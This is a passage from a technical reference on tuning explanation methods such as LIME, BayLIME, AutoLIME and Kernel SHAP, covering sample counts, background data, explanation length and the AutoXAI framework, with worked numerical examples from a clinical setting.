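When the model is slow, drawing more samples may not be an option. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, give the example of a large image classifier for which a 20-second limit allows only about 100 samples. Their method, BayLIME, makes up for missing samples with a prior, an estimate of the coefficients that exists before sampling starts. It can come from explanations of similar inputs or from a different explainer. In the simplest case, with one feature and equal weights $w$, the explanation is

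$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\hat\beta$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from $n$ samples, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ express confidence in the prior and in the samples. If $\lambda/\alpha$ is 200 and the weights are 1, the prior counts for as much as 200 samples. LIME's ridge penalty is the special case in which the prior estimate is zero, a guess that no feature matters.

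BayLIME's prior stays the same across runs and kernel widths, so it makes the explanation less sensitive to both. Zhao and colleagues repeated explanations 200 times on house-price data and found that an informative prior made them agree much more when samples were few. Without an informative prior, BayLIME was indistinguishable from LIME. With some priors, agreement fell and then rose as they added samples, because the constant prior determines the explanation when samples are few and the data determine it when samples are many, leaving runs to agree least in between.

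But agreement between runs that share a prior is weak evidence that the explanation is right. With no samples, BayLIME would give the same explanation every time but reveal nothing new about the model. Zhao and colleagues admit that a bad prior could produce explanations that are "consistently and robustly bad". To test correctness, they planted hidden triggers in image classifiers and measured how well each explanation's highlighted area overlapped the trigger, with 1 as a perfect match. BayLIME scored 0.406 and 0.637 on two types of trigger, against 0.385 and 0.599 for LIME, so a relevant prior helped a little.

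### Letting the residuals choose the width

Porcari, Breschi and Formentin (2025), in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, object that OptiLIME's fixed target imposes the same rigid trade-off between fit and repeatability everywhere. Their method, AutoLIME, has no target and instead solves two nested problems. The inner problem fits LIME's surrogate at a given width, and the outer one chooses the width whose residuals have the lowest total Huber loss. This loss squares small residuals but grows only linearly for large ones, so a few outliers matter less. AutoLIME first rescales the residuals by their overall size, so the outer problem favors a surrogate that is very close for most samples and badly wrong for a few over one that is moderately wrong everywhere.

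Porcari and colleagues tested AutoLIME on a neural network with three inputs that predicts the motion of an unbalanced disk. AutoLIME sensibly chose a wide kernel where the network is nearly linear, about twice the sampling distribution's standard deviation, and a narrow one where it curves sharply, about half a standard deviation. Porcari and colleagues call the wider kernel more stable, but they report no repeated runs, and their outer problem includes no measure of repeatability. Like OptiLIME, AutoLIME relies on the assumption that a wider kernel gives more stable explanations.

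### What computation can and cannot buy

At any fixed kernel width, the differences between runs are sampling noise, and enough samples will remove them. The number needed depends mostly on where the samples fall. For a smooth model with ten features, halving LIME's kernel width takes 256 times as many samples to keep the slopes equally repeatable, but no extra samples if they are drawn locally. Even a moderate number can be too many for a slow model. If 100 samples take 20 seconds, 5,000 take about 17 minutes.

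The right kernel width depends on what the user wants to know, and more computation can't settle it. With unlimited samples, LIME gives a repeatable explanation at each width, but the explanations differ between widths. For a tree model, they range from all zeros at small widths to a summary of the whole model at large ones. A physician worried about measurement error in a blood test needs a neighbourhood about as large as that error. A physician who wants to know what a year of treatment might change needs a much larger neighbourhood, where a straight line is likely to fit less well.

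## Kernel SHAP's sample count and background data

Kernel SHAP has no kernel width to tune. Its weights are fixed, and other weights would generally not give Shapley values. The model, the input and the background data determine the exact Shapley values, and the number of sampled coalitions only affects how close the estimate comes to them. Sampling more coalitions makes the estimate more accurate and more repeatable, and the only drawback is longer computing time.

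Background data works differently, because changing it changes the exact answer.

### Where more coalitions stop helping

With $M$ features, there are $2^M$ coalitions. Kernel SHAP's constraint accounts for the empty and full ones, so the other $2^M - 2$ determine how the total is divided among the features. There are 254 of these for eight features and 1,022 for ten. Once Kernel SHAP has evaluated them all, the regression gives the exact Shapley values for the chosen background data, and increasing the sample count has no further effect.

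The documentation for SHAP, the Python library that contains Kernel SHAP, currently gives a default of $2M + 2{,}048$ samples, the same as Seldon's. The table compares this default with the number of informative coalitions.

| Features | Informative coalitions | Default samples | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 254 | 2,064 | all |
| 10 | 1,022 | 2,068 | all |
| 11 | 2,046 | 2,070 | all |
| 12 | 4,094 | 2,072 | 51% |
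| 15 | 32,766 | 2,078 | 6% |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 2,088 | 0.2% |

The default is therefore enough for up to 11 features. However, since version 0.47.0 the library keeps only ten features by default, so the user has to change that setting to get exact values for an 11-feature model. The diabetes data on which Cugny and colleagues tune explainers has ten features, so every sample count from 1,022 upwards has the same effect.

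The limit works this way only if the software avoids drawing the same coalition twice. Musco and Witter (2024) point out in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that sampling with repeats can stay inaccurate even after $2^M$ draws. The SHAP library avoids this by evaluating every coalition of a given size whenever the budget allows.

### How fast the estimate converges

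With more features, Kernel SHAP has to sample coalitions. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explained one prediction from census income data 250 times and split the squared error into variance, the scatter of the runs around their own average, and bias, the squared distance from that average to the exact values. Almost all of the error was variance, and it fell in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of sampled coalitions. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many coalitions.

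Repeatability is therefore much more informative for Kernel SHAP than for LIME, whose surrogate can be the same in every run and still fit the model badly. If Kernel SHAP's error is nearly all variance, the average squared difference between two independent runs is about twice the average squared error of one run. A user can then estimate the error by running Kernel SHAP a few times on the same background, without computing the exact values, which would take too long.

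The sampling error comes from interactions between features. For the additive model $f = 4a + 3b + c$, the surrogate fits every coalition perfectly, so a few coalitions are enough to find the exact values. Error appears when a feature's effect depends on which other features are present. Musco and Witter's bound for their own sampling method makes this precise:

$$\|\phi - \tilde\phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

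Here $\phi$ is the exact attribution, $\tilde\phi$ is the estimate, and $\epsilon$ shrinks as the sample grows. The number $\gamma$ measures how badly the best additive surrogate fits the coalition values, and it is zero for an additive model. In the paper's experiments, every regression-based method, including Kernel SHAP, had larger errors when $\gamma$ was larger.

### Better ways to pick coalitions

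Covert and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needs fewer samples with paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition along with its complement, the set of all the other features. On four datasets, the original method needed between 2.5 and 14 times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same error, and about nine times on average.

We can see why pairing helps from the earlier model, which outputs 1 only when $a$ and $b$ are both present and has an exact attribution of $(0.5, 0.5)$. If Kernel SHAP evaluates only the coalition $\{a\}$, the output is 0, so it attributes 0 to $a$ and must attribute 1 to $b$ to satisfy the constraint. If it also evaluates $\{b\}$, the two errors cancel and it returns the exact attribution.

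The cancellation extends to any number of features, by a short calculation that is this reference's own. The constraint fixes the sum of the surrogate's outputs for a coalition and its complement, so the regression can only fit their difference. Write $z_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is in the coalition and 0 if it isn't. An interaction between features $i$ and $j$ adds a multiple of $z_iz_j$ to the first output and the same multiple of $(1-z_i)(1-z_j)$ to the second, and

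$$z_i z_j - (1-z_i)(1-z_j) = z_i + z_j - 1$$

The right-hand side is linear and symmetric in the two features, so the regression splits the interaction evenly between them, as Shapley values do. Given enough pairs to determine the coefficients, only interactions among three or more features cause sampling error.

Musco and Witter also changed the probabilities. With ten features, Kernel SHAP draws a coalition of either one or nine features 39 per cent of the time and a coalition of five 7 per cent of the time. Their method, Leverage SHAP, makes all nine sizes equally likely. It is named after leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression can influence the result. Musco and Witter proved that the number of coalitions Leverage SHAP needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Kernel SHAP had no comparable guarantee at the time, though they credit Tyler Chen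 and colleagues with proving one in 2025.

The tests used eight datasets and tree models whose exact Shapley values a faster algorithm can compute. With 100 coalitions on the ten-feature diabetes data, the typical error was 24 per cent of the attribution vector's length for basic Kernel SHAP, 9 per cent for the SHAP library's version, which already uses pairing, and 5 per cent for Leverage SHAP. On the dataset with the largest errors, the library's version had an error of 15 per cent and Leverage SHAP 12 per cent. These gains matter for models with many features or slow predictions. With ten features, the library's default budget already gives exact values.

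### Choosing the count from a margin of error

A user who can say how much error is acceptable doesn't need to guess a sample count. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation of any attribution falls below a chosen fraction $t$, such as 0.01, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. Because variance falls as $1/n$, a user can predict from the same quantities how many coalitions this will take. If the largest standard deviation is 3 per cent of the gap after 500 coalitions, reaching 1 per cent will take about nine times as many, or 4,500 in total. In their tests, these predictions were too high at first and improved as samples accumulated.

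The rule stabilizes the overall attributions more than their ranking. Two features whose attributions differ by half a per cent of the gap can still swap ranks after the rule is satisfied. A user who cares about the ranking needs to test it directly, with a test like the one Zhou and colleagues built into stabilized LIME.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, let the user set the margin in the units of the attribution. Their BayesSHAP is a Bayesian version of Kernel SHAP's regression that puts a credible interval around each attribution, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. It starts with a small number $S$ of samples and estimates how many more it needs:

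$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/q)^2} - S$$

Here $s^2$ is the surrogate's weighted squared error on the first samples, $\bar\pi$ is their average weight, and $q$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but in the formula it is half the width. Halving $W$ quadruples the total number of samples, so a user who needed 1,000 samples for a margin of 0.1 would need 4,000 for 0.05.

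BayesSHAP treats the surrogate's misfit as random noise, which makes its intervals too wide when there are few features. With ten features, using all 1,022 coalitions gives exact Shapley values, but the interval still has some width if the features interact. A tuner should check the limit of $2^M - 2$ coalitions for $M$ features before using the formula.

### Two backgrounds, two exact answers

In the earlier example, the model is $f = 4a + 3b + c$ and the patient has 0.5 on all three measurements. The physician could compare this patient with healthy volunteers, who average 0 on each measurement, or with the clinic's other patients, who average 0.5 on $a$, 0 on $b$ and 1 on $c$.

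| Background | Baseline | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Other patients | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Both rows are exact, and each adds up to the prediction of 4 when the baseline is included. Compared with the volunteers, $a$ is the main reason for this patient's high prediction. Compared with the other patients, $a$ contributes nothing because its value is typical of the clinic, and $c$ now lowers the prediction. The rows differ because they compare the patient with different groups, so sampling more coalitions would not make them agree.

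For a linear model only the averages of the background matter. When features interact, the combinations matter too. Take $f = ab$, a patient with $a = b = 1$, and three backgrounds that all average 0.5 on both features:

| Background rows $(a, b)$ | Baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (0.375, 0.375) |

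The last row is what remains if someone summarises either of the other two backgrounds by its average, and its attribution matches neither.

The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set as background for small problems, and a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. This common advice warrants caution because k-means replaces each group of similar rows with its centre, which can lose combinations of features in the way the table shows.

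Since 2024, the R package kernelshap has been able to draw 200 random rows from the data being explained if the user supplies no background data, according to the release notes on ModelOriented's package page. A patient's attribution can then depend on which other patients are in the same batch.

### How many background rows

Using a random subset of the training data as background data adds its own sampling error. Using more rows reduces this error, which remains even when Kernel SHAP evaluates every coalition.

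In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on a neural network that predicts death in intensive care from 21 variables. For each background size, from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds and used each one to explain the predictions for 13,476 patients. They used DeepExplainer, a SHAP method for neural networks, so their figures apply to Kernel SHAP only by analogy, though the background has the same role in both.

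Averaging over ten times as many rows should cut the variance about tenfold. Between 100 and 1,000 rows, the variance fell by a factor of 14 for age, 11 for systolic blood pressure and 5 for heart rate. Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total attribution over all patients and checked whether two backgrounds put the same variables in each quarter of the ranking. The average Jaccard index rose from 0.87 to 0.92. A stricter score, based on which variables directly follow each other, rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. Variables in the middle of the ranking moved the most. Since these rankings sum attributions over thousands of patients, the ranking for a single patient is probably less stable.

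*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used Kernel SHAP to explain single predictions five times each, with a different background of 100 rows each time, a size common in SHAP tutorials. Three of the four datasets have at most ten features. For those, the study evaluated every coalition, so disagreement between runs of the same model had to come from the background.

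The stability of the top-ranked feature varied a lot between datasets. For a transformer network trained on a small diabetes dataset, the feature with the largest average attribution came first in about 96 per cent of runs. For the same type of network on 45,000 credit records, the figure was 70 per cent, and two runs had different top features 43 per cent of the time. The attributions had changed very little, but Hwang and colleagues think many of them were nearly tied, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

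They also tried choosing the 100 rows more carefully. Compress Then Explain, which picks rows to represent the whole training set, reduced the disagreement over the top feature from 43 to 32 per cent. K-means made the runs agree much more closely, but often on a different answer from the one the full training set gives. For a decision tree on the credit data, they compared each explanation's top three features with those from the full training set. They counted how often the two lists differed by more than the average difference between moderately shuffled copies of one ranking. The lists differed by that much in 6 per cent of comparisons with random rows, 16 per cent with Compress Then Explain and 89 per cent with k-means.

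So a tuner who selects a background for repeatability alone could easily choose k-means and move away from the full-data explanation. Using more random rows improves both repeatability and closeness to that explanation, but increases computation. The number of model runs is the number of coalitions times the number of background rows, so ten features, which have 1,022 coalitions, and 100 rows take 102,200 runs per explanation. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit predictions once, or roughly ten seconds each. With ten features, any time left after evaluating all 1,022 coalitions should go into background rows.

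Reusing one saved random background also makes Kernel SHAP repeatable, but, as with fixing LIME's random seed, every run then contains the same sampling error, so comparing runs can no longer reveal it.

### Exact values can still describe the model badly

Slack and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty. As samples accumulate, uncertainty about the attribution goes to zero, while the gap between the linear surrogate and the model settles at a fixed value. For the model that needs both $a$ and $b$, the gap remains even with the exact attribution, $(0.5, 0.5)$. That attribution implies that removing $a$ lowers the output by 0.5, but it actually lowers it by 1.

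Exact Shapley values can be even further from the model's behaviour near the patient, because they compare the patient with a background that may be far away. For example, let $f = a^2$, with $a = 1$ for the patient and $a = -1$ in the background. The model outputs 1 in both cases, so the exact Shapley value of $a$ is zero, and a larger sample count wouldn't change that. But the slope at $a = 1$ is 2, so a measurement error of 0.1 changes the prediction by about 0.2.

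A tuner that scores Kernel SHAP with noise-based infidelity can't fix this by adding coalitions, but it can change the score by changing the background. For $f = 4a + 3b + c$ and the patient at 0.5 on every feature, a background of −0.5 on every feature makes each difference one unit. The contributions are then $(4, 3, 1)$, the same as the slopes, and infidelity falls from $6.5s^2$ to zero. This background scores best only because of the units of measurement, and a different one would score best if the laboratory changed them. The user should choose the background before the search begins, based on whom the physician wants to compare the patient with.

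## How many features to show

With the background chosen and enough samples drawn, the physician still has an attribution for every measurement but wants a short list. An explainer can either select a few features and refit its surrogate on those alone, or compute the full attribution and drop the smallest entries. The two methods can give the same features different attributions. The number of features shown also affects the explanation's correctness and stability.

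### How each method picks its features

Ribeiro and colleagues selected features with the lasso, but LIME's code uses it only on request. LIME shows ten features by default for text and tables. If the limit is above six, it fits one regression on all the features and keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and value. If the limit is six or fewer, it uses forward selection, which repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the fit. Lowering the limit from seven to six therefore also changes the selection method, so the six features may not be a subset of the seven. In either case, LIME then refits the surrogate on the selected features.

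In the SHAP library, the setting is called `l1_reg`. It accepts a fixed number of features, a penalty strength for the lasso, or one of two statistical criteria, AIC and BIC, which set the number automatically. The library used to apply AIC when the sample covered less than a fifth of the coalitions and keep every feature otherwise, but it now defaults to ten features. So neither library shortens the explanation of the physician's ten measurements unless the user asks it to.

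AIC and BIC add a penalty for each feature to a measure of misfit. The penalty is 2 for AIC and the logarithm of the number of data rows for BIC, which is 7.6 for 2,000 rows. The misfit term grows with the number of rows, so at 2,000 rows a feature needs to cut the squared error by only about 0.1 per cent to be kept under AIC, and about 0.4 per cent under BIC. At 20,000 rows, these thresholds fall to 0.01 and 0.05 per cent. Statisticians designed these criteria for noisy data, where more observations justify more detail. Here, though, a user who draws more coalitions may get a longer explanation of the same prediction.

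### Cutting and refitting

The model is again $f = 4a + 3b + c$, with a baseline of 0 and a patient whose features all equal 1. The prediction is 8, and the exact contributions, $(4, 3, 1)$, equal the slopes. The physician wants to see two features.

Cutting the last entry gives $(4, 3, 0)$, which sums to 7. Kernel SHAP's refit must still sum to 8, so if $a$ gets $p$, $b$ gets $8 - p$. With three features, all six informative coalitions have the same weight, and their total squared error is

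$$2(4-p)^2 + 2(5-p)^2 + 2$$

This is smallest at $p = 4.5$, so the refit gives $(4.5, 3.5, 0)$, splitting the credit for $c$ evenly between the other two. LIME's refit has an intercept, which absorbs the average effect of $c$. Because LIME also draws the columns independently, it returns $(4, 3, 0)$ here, apart from sampling noise.

The refit splits the dropped features' total contribution evenly among the kept features for any model, provided that Kernel SHAP evaluates every coalition. Among attributions with the right sum, the weighted error grows equally fast in every direction away from the exact Shapley values, so the refit gives the nearest such attribution with zeros for the dropped features. The even split can badly distort small attributions. Suppose a model has 15 features, Kernel SHAP keeps five, and each of the ten dropped features contributes −0.1. Splitting their total of −1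 five ways takes 0.2 from each kept feature, so one with a true contribution of 0.15 appears as −0.05, with the wrong sign.

Whether the cut or the refit is more correct depends on the test. The table gives infidelity under random noise and under random removal of features, as defined earlier.

| Explanation | Sum | Infidelity, noise | Infidelity, removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, (4, 3, 1) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
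| Cut, (4, 3, 0) | 7 | $s^2$ | 0.5 |
| Refitted, (4.5, 3.5, 0) | 8 | $1.5s^2$ | 0.375 |

The cut explanation has the right slopes for $a$ and $b$, so it does better with noise. The refit overstates both slopes, but its errors partly cancel when several features are removed together, so it does better with removal. A physician who wants to know how much an error in one blood test matters should prefer the cut. Someone who needs the listed numbers to account for the whole prediction might prefer the refit, though a cut list with an extra line reading "all other features: 1" would also add up without misstating anything.

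### A near tie at the cut-off

Limiting the number of features in an explanation forces the explainer to rank them, and small errors can change the ranking. When Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary LIME 100 times on their breast cancer data with a limit of five features, only three appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

Small estimation errors can easily change which features are shown. Suppose there is room for only one of two features, with true attributions of 1.00 and 0.98, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The weaker feature ranks higher in 39 per cent of runs, so two runs show different features almost half the time. When they do, one attribution goes from about 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to about 1, a jump of 1.4 in Euclidean distance. If both features were shown, their attributions would typically differ by about 0.1 between runs. Reducing the share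 of run pairs that show different features to below 1 per cent would take roughly 100 times as many samples.

More samples can't help when two features nearly tie and their order changes between similar inputs. For example, two features might each contribute 3 times their value, with one patient having values of 1.00 and 0.99 and another having 0.99 and 1.00. The full explanations differ by 3 units per unit of change in the input. If the list shows only the larger contribution, the two patients get different features, and the Lipschitz ratio rises to 300. This ratio grows without limit as the patients become more alike.

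Showing every feature whose attribution exceeds a minimum size gives a more stable explanation than showing a fixed number of features. With a minimum of 0.1, a feature's displayed attribution jumps by 0.1 when it crosses the threshold, whereas with a fixed number, two features tied for the last place can swap, and the jump is as large as their attributions. The drawback of a minimum size is that the explanation's length varies from patient to patient. The lasso on its own causes no jump, because it shrinks a coefficient smoothly to zero before dropping it. LIME and Kernel SHAP both refit after selecting features, which undoes the shrinkage and brings the jump back.

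### Five features, 160 predictions

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) tested how much a strict limit of five features worsens explanations. They chose five because psychological studies found that people could handle only four or five interacting variables at once. They trained a neural network on each of 16 datasets and explained ten predictions from each. Their explanations use yes/no features, so they turned the columns into indicators such as "income above 65,000". For each explained input, they drew 5,000 neighbours by flipping each indicator with a probability of 27 per cent, and they gave all five explainers the same neighbours.

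Two of the explainers, MIP and IHT, were the researchers' own. Their explanations must show at most five features and match the model's output exactly at the explained input, a condition the researchers call anchoring. Anchoring resembles Kernel SHAP's sum constraint. MIP searches for the best such explanation with an exact solver, and IHT finds an approximate one in about a tenth of a second. The third explainer is a version of MIP with a looser limit. The others are LIME and MAPLE, another method that fits local linear models.

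| Explainer | Features shown | Reproduces the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MIP | 5 | always |
| IHT | 5 | always |
| LIME | 5 | never |
| Relaxed MIP | 13 to 1,413, by dataset | always |
| MAPLE | 1 to 598, by dataset | in 16% of tasks |

In seven of the 80 classification tasks, LIME's surrogate differed by more than 1 from the prediction it was meant to explain. The two classes are −1 and +1, so an error that large puts the surrogate on the wrong side of zero.

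One of the two scores Koriche and colleagues gave the explanations was fidelity error, which is the surrogate's average squared error over the neighbours, divided by four. LIME's fidelity error was slightly lower than MIP's on 13 of the 16 datasets; on census income data, for example, it was 0.144 against 0.152. LIME's advantage tended to be larger where it missed the prediction by more, with a correlation of 0.92.

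Relevance error is measured only on the neighbours to which the explanation gives the same score as the explained input. For a classifier, it is the share of these neighbours that the model puts in the other class. If an explanation for an approved loan lists high income and low debt, a relevance error of 0.02 means that the model refuses 2 per cent of the neighbours who also have both. LIME had a higher relevance error than MIP on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. Its error was typically 1.3 times as large, but on a credit dataset it was 0.043 against 0.007. On the four datasets where the number of samples was varied, LIME did worse with 100,000 samples than MIP and IHT did with 100.

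Koriche and colleagues attribute this to the missing anchor. They may be right, but only if anchoring leads the search to different features. Unless some coefficients cancel, the neighbours with the same score are those that match the explained input on all five listed features, so the measure depends on which features are listed and not on the size of their coefficients. Rescaling LIME's coefficients to reproduce the prediction would therefore leave its relevance error unchanged. Koriche and colleagues also designed MIP and IHT with relevance as the goal, so some advantage on it is unsurprising.

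### Does a longer list always fit better?

Adding a feature to a surrogate fitted by plain least squares can worsen its fit to new samples, even though it can't worsen the fit to the original ones. This is because the extra coefficient may be fitting chance patterns in the original samples.

*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) plots fidelity against the number of features for models that give each case several labels, such as the moods of a piece of music. The explanations are global surrogates, which describe a whole model instead of one prediction. White measured fidelity by AUC. For a given label, this is the chance that the surrogate ranks a case to which the model gave that label above a case to which it did not, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

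Decision-tree surrogates did best with few features. On the music data, their AUC was 0.858 with about three features and 0.764 with about 20. On yeast genes, it fell from 0.828 with six features to 0.741 with 50. When the list was very short, Lasso surrogates sometimes found the best feature and sometimes did little better than chance. White's method, FLEX, improved steadily as the list grew and reached 0.969 on the music data with every feature included.

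The comparison favours FLEX, however, because White fitted and scored it on the same half of the data, but fitted the trees and the lasso on one half and scored them on the other. Overfitting lowered the trees' scores, but White could not have detected it from FLEX's scores. The claim that the choice of length is "inconsequential for fidelity" with FLEX therefore needs a test on new data.

For LIME, overfitting is probably a minor concern at the usual sample sizes. Koriche and colleagues checked their five-feature explanations on fresh neighbours, and the average fidelity errors changed by at most 0.005. When they varied the limit from one to eight features on four datasets, relevance error fell at every step for MIP and IHT, but not always for LIME. On COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, LIME's error with eight features was about four times MIP's. Anyone free to choose the length should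 plot error on fresh samples against the number of features and look for the point where the curve flattens, since the longest list will always fit the original samples best.

### Letting a confidence level set the length

The user can also fix the required correctness and let the length follow. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, do this with conformal prediction, a technique that uses past cases to set a threshold with a stated error rate. An explanation counts as sufficient if the model still predicts the same class when it sees only the highlighted part of the image. With a confidence level of 95 per cent, the method works like this:

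1. For each image in a calibration set, it finds the highest attribution threshold at which the part above the threshold is still sufficient.
2. It picks a common threshold that about 95 per cent of those image-specific thresholds reach or exceed.
3. For a new image, it shows everything above the common threshold, however much that is.

The table gives results for Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The attributions come from FastSHAP, a neural network trained to estimate Shapley values. The method shows or hides whole patches of similar pixels.

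| Confidence level | Share of the image shown | Same class predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 23% | 90.1% |
| 90% | 27% | 92.9% |
| 95% | 37% | 96.0% |
| 99% | 59% | 98.8% |

Going from 95 to 99 per cent requires adding more of the image to the explanation than going from 85 to 95 does. Users can see this trade-off in the table, but a fixed limit on the explanation's length would have hidden it.

The guarantee didn't always hold. At 95 per cent confidence, the model predicted the same class for only 90.5 per cent of pet photographs, and for 84.8 per cent of Imagenette images when the method selected single pixels instead of patches. One likely reason is that the method assumes a larger region is at least as good as a smaller one. Even if a smaller region is enough for the model to predict "spaniel", lowering the threshold may add a patch that looks more like a terrier.

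Kernel SHAP did badly at keeping explanations small. With patches at 95 per cent confidence, it needed between 94 and 99 per cent of the image on average across six datasets. On a dataset of animal photographs, the mean size was 0.945 and the standard deviation was 0.228. That is the largest standard deviation possible for a quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean, and it occurs only when every value is 0 or 1. So the method must have shown practically the whole image about 94.5 per cent of the time and practically nothing the rest of the time. The predicted class stayed the same in 95.7 per cent of cases, which satisfies the guarantee, but showing all or none of an image doesn't identify which parts mattered. A correctness target therefore needs to be combined with a limit on size.

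### Other ways to measure size

Unlike a count, the following measures take account of how the attribution is spread. Each starts from the absolute attributions.

- Entropy, which Bhatt and colleagues use, is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total. Raising $e$ to this power gives an effective number of features, which equals $k$ when $k$ features share the total equally.
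- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is 0 when all features have equal attributions and approaches 1 when one feature has everything. For $M$ features it is $\sum_i\sum_j \big||\phi_i|-|\phi_j|\big| \,/\, \big(2M\sum_i|\phi_i|\big)$.
- The 80 per cent count is the smallest number of features that together hold 80 per cent of the total.

| Attribution | Count | Effective number | Gini | 80% count |
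|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 1) | 3 | 2.6 | 0.25 | 2 |
| (4, 3, 0) | 2 | 2.0 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Five features with 20% each | 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 4 |
| One with 80%, twenty with 1% each | 21 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 1 |

Which of the last two rows is more compact depends on the measure. The explanation with five equal features is much shorter by count, but the list of 21 is more compact by the other three measures because one feature has most of the total attribution.

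The Gini coefficient also depends on how many features the model ignores. If the model behind $(4, 3, 1)$ had seven more inputs and ignored them all, the coefficient would rise from 0.25 to 0.78, while the effective number and the 80 per cent count would stay the same. The Gini coefficient is therefore safe only for comparing explanations of the same model.

Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, used two of these measures on explanations of whole models. For a seven-feature linear model of mobile phone prices, the Gini coefficient was 0.556 for SHAP, 0.531 for LIME, and 0.616 for a Shapley attribution that divides up the variance of the predictions. The 80 per cent count was three features for all three methods. For a 15-feature model of retail orders, the count was six for the variance-based attribution and ten for a version of SHAP for tree models.

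Much of this difference probably comes from the units. Variance is a squared quantity, so if independent features typically contribute in the ratio 4 : 3 : 1, their shares of the variance are in the ratio 16 : 9 : 1. The smallest feature's share drops from 12.5 per cent to under 4, although the model hasn't changed. Delbianco and Tohmé also checked how far the retail model's predictions moved when they reset features to a baseline in order of importance. The tree version of SHAP scored 0.390 and the variance-based attribution 0.380, against 0.325 for a random order, so the more concentrated attribution was no more faithful by this test. Tuning for concentration could therefore favour a method only because it uses a squared scale.

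### What a short list can hide

Suppose that $c$ in the running example is the patient's type of insurance, which should not affect a medical prediction, and that the clinic treats anyone who scores above 7.5. The patient scores 8 with $c$ and would score 7 without it, so they are treated because of their insurance. Yet $c$ has only an eighth of the attribution, so a limit of two features would leave it out of the explanation, as would the 80 per cent rule.

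A reader can tell that the cut list, $(4, 3, 0)$, is incomplete because its entries sum to 1 less than the prediction. Kernel SHAP's refitted list, $(4.5, 3.5, 0)$, sums exactly to the prediction, so the reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Adding a line with the total for the remaining features helps, but contributions of 5 and −5 would cancel in that total. Also reporting the sum of their absolute values would reveal them. Even then, someone checking for an improper feature should request that feature's attribution specifically, whatever its rank, and compute it before any selection step, because a zero in a shortened explanation may only mean that the feature was left out.

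A short list can also make an explanation look definite when its weight is spread over many features. White compared six types of classifier on a collection of emails. For one label, a single word had about ten times the average weight in FLEX's explanation, and the logistic regression, the random forest and the nearest-neighbour classifier all ranked it first internally. For another, the weight was spread over more than 600 words, and the logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour classifier shared none of their 20 most important words. Across the email labels, the classifiers tended to agree more when the weight was more concentrated, with a rank correlation of 0.57. White found a similar link on one other dataset but no statistically significant one on the remaining three.

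Five words would be a fair summary for the first label but a small and somewhat arbitrary sample for the second. A reader couldn't tell these cases apart from the list alone, but could if it also showed the five words' share of the total attribution.

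## AutoXAI: one weighted score for three properties

The explainer, the number of samples and the length of the explanation all affect correctness, continuity and compactness, so a user who chooses them one at a time may miss a better combination. AutoXAI, a framework from Cugny and colleagues, chooses them together. It tries many versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP, scores each one on the three properties, and ranks them by a weighted sum of the scores. For the physician's diabetes data, it ranks a one-feature LIME explanation first, but that result depends on small details of the weights and the scaling.

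### The search loop

AutoXAI works like this:

1. The user picks a question from a prepared list, such as "Why this prediction?", and a type of explanation, such as a list of features. AutoXAI keeps the explainers and metrics that fit.
2. The user gives each property a weight. The default is 1, and a weight of 0 means that AutoXAI ignores the property.
3. For each explainer, an optimiser proposes settings.
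4. The explainer runs with those settings and explains a set of predictions.
5. AutoXAI scores the explanations on each property, puts the scores on a common scale and combines them into one total.
6. The optimiser uses the total to propose new settings, and the loop returns to step 4.

The total for an explainer with settings $h$ is

$$A(h) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{q=1}^{c} w_q\,\mathrm{sc}_q\big(m_q(h)\big)$$

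where $c$ is the number of properties, $m_q(h)$ is the raw score on property $q$, $w_q$ is its weight, and $\mathrm{sc}_q$ is a scaling function based on earlier results. In the first round there are no earlier results, so AutoXAI sets the scale from the scores that the explainers get with their default settings.

AutoXAI measures correctness by noise-based infidelity, continuity by the local Lipschitz ratio and compactness by the number of features, and scales all three scores so that higher is better. For the Lipschitz ratio, it searches for the neighbour with the highest ratio in a box as wide as each measurement's standard deviation. A good laboratory's errors in blood measurements should be much smaller than this standard deviation. PnPXAI, a later Python package, evaluates the same three properties.

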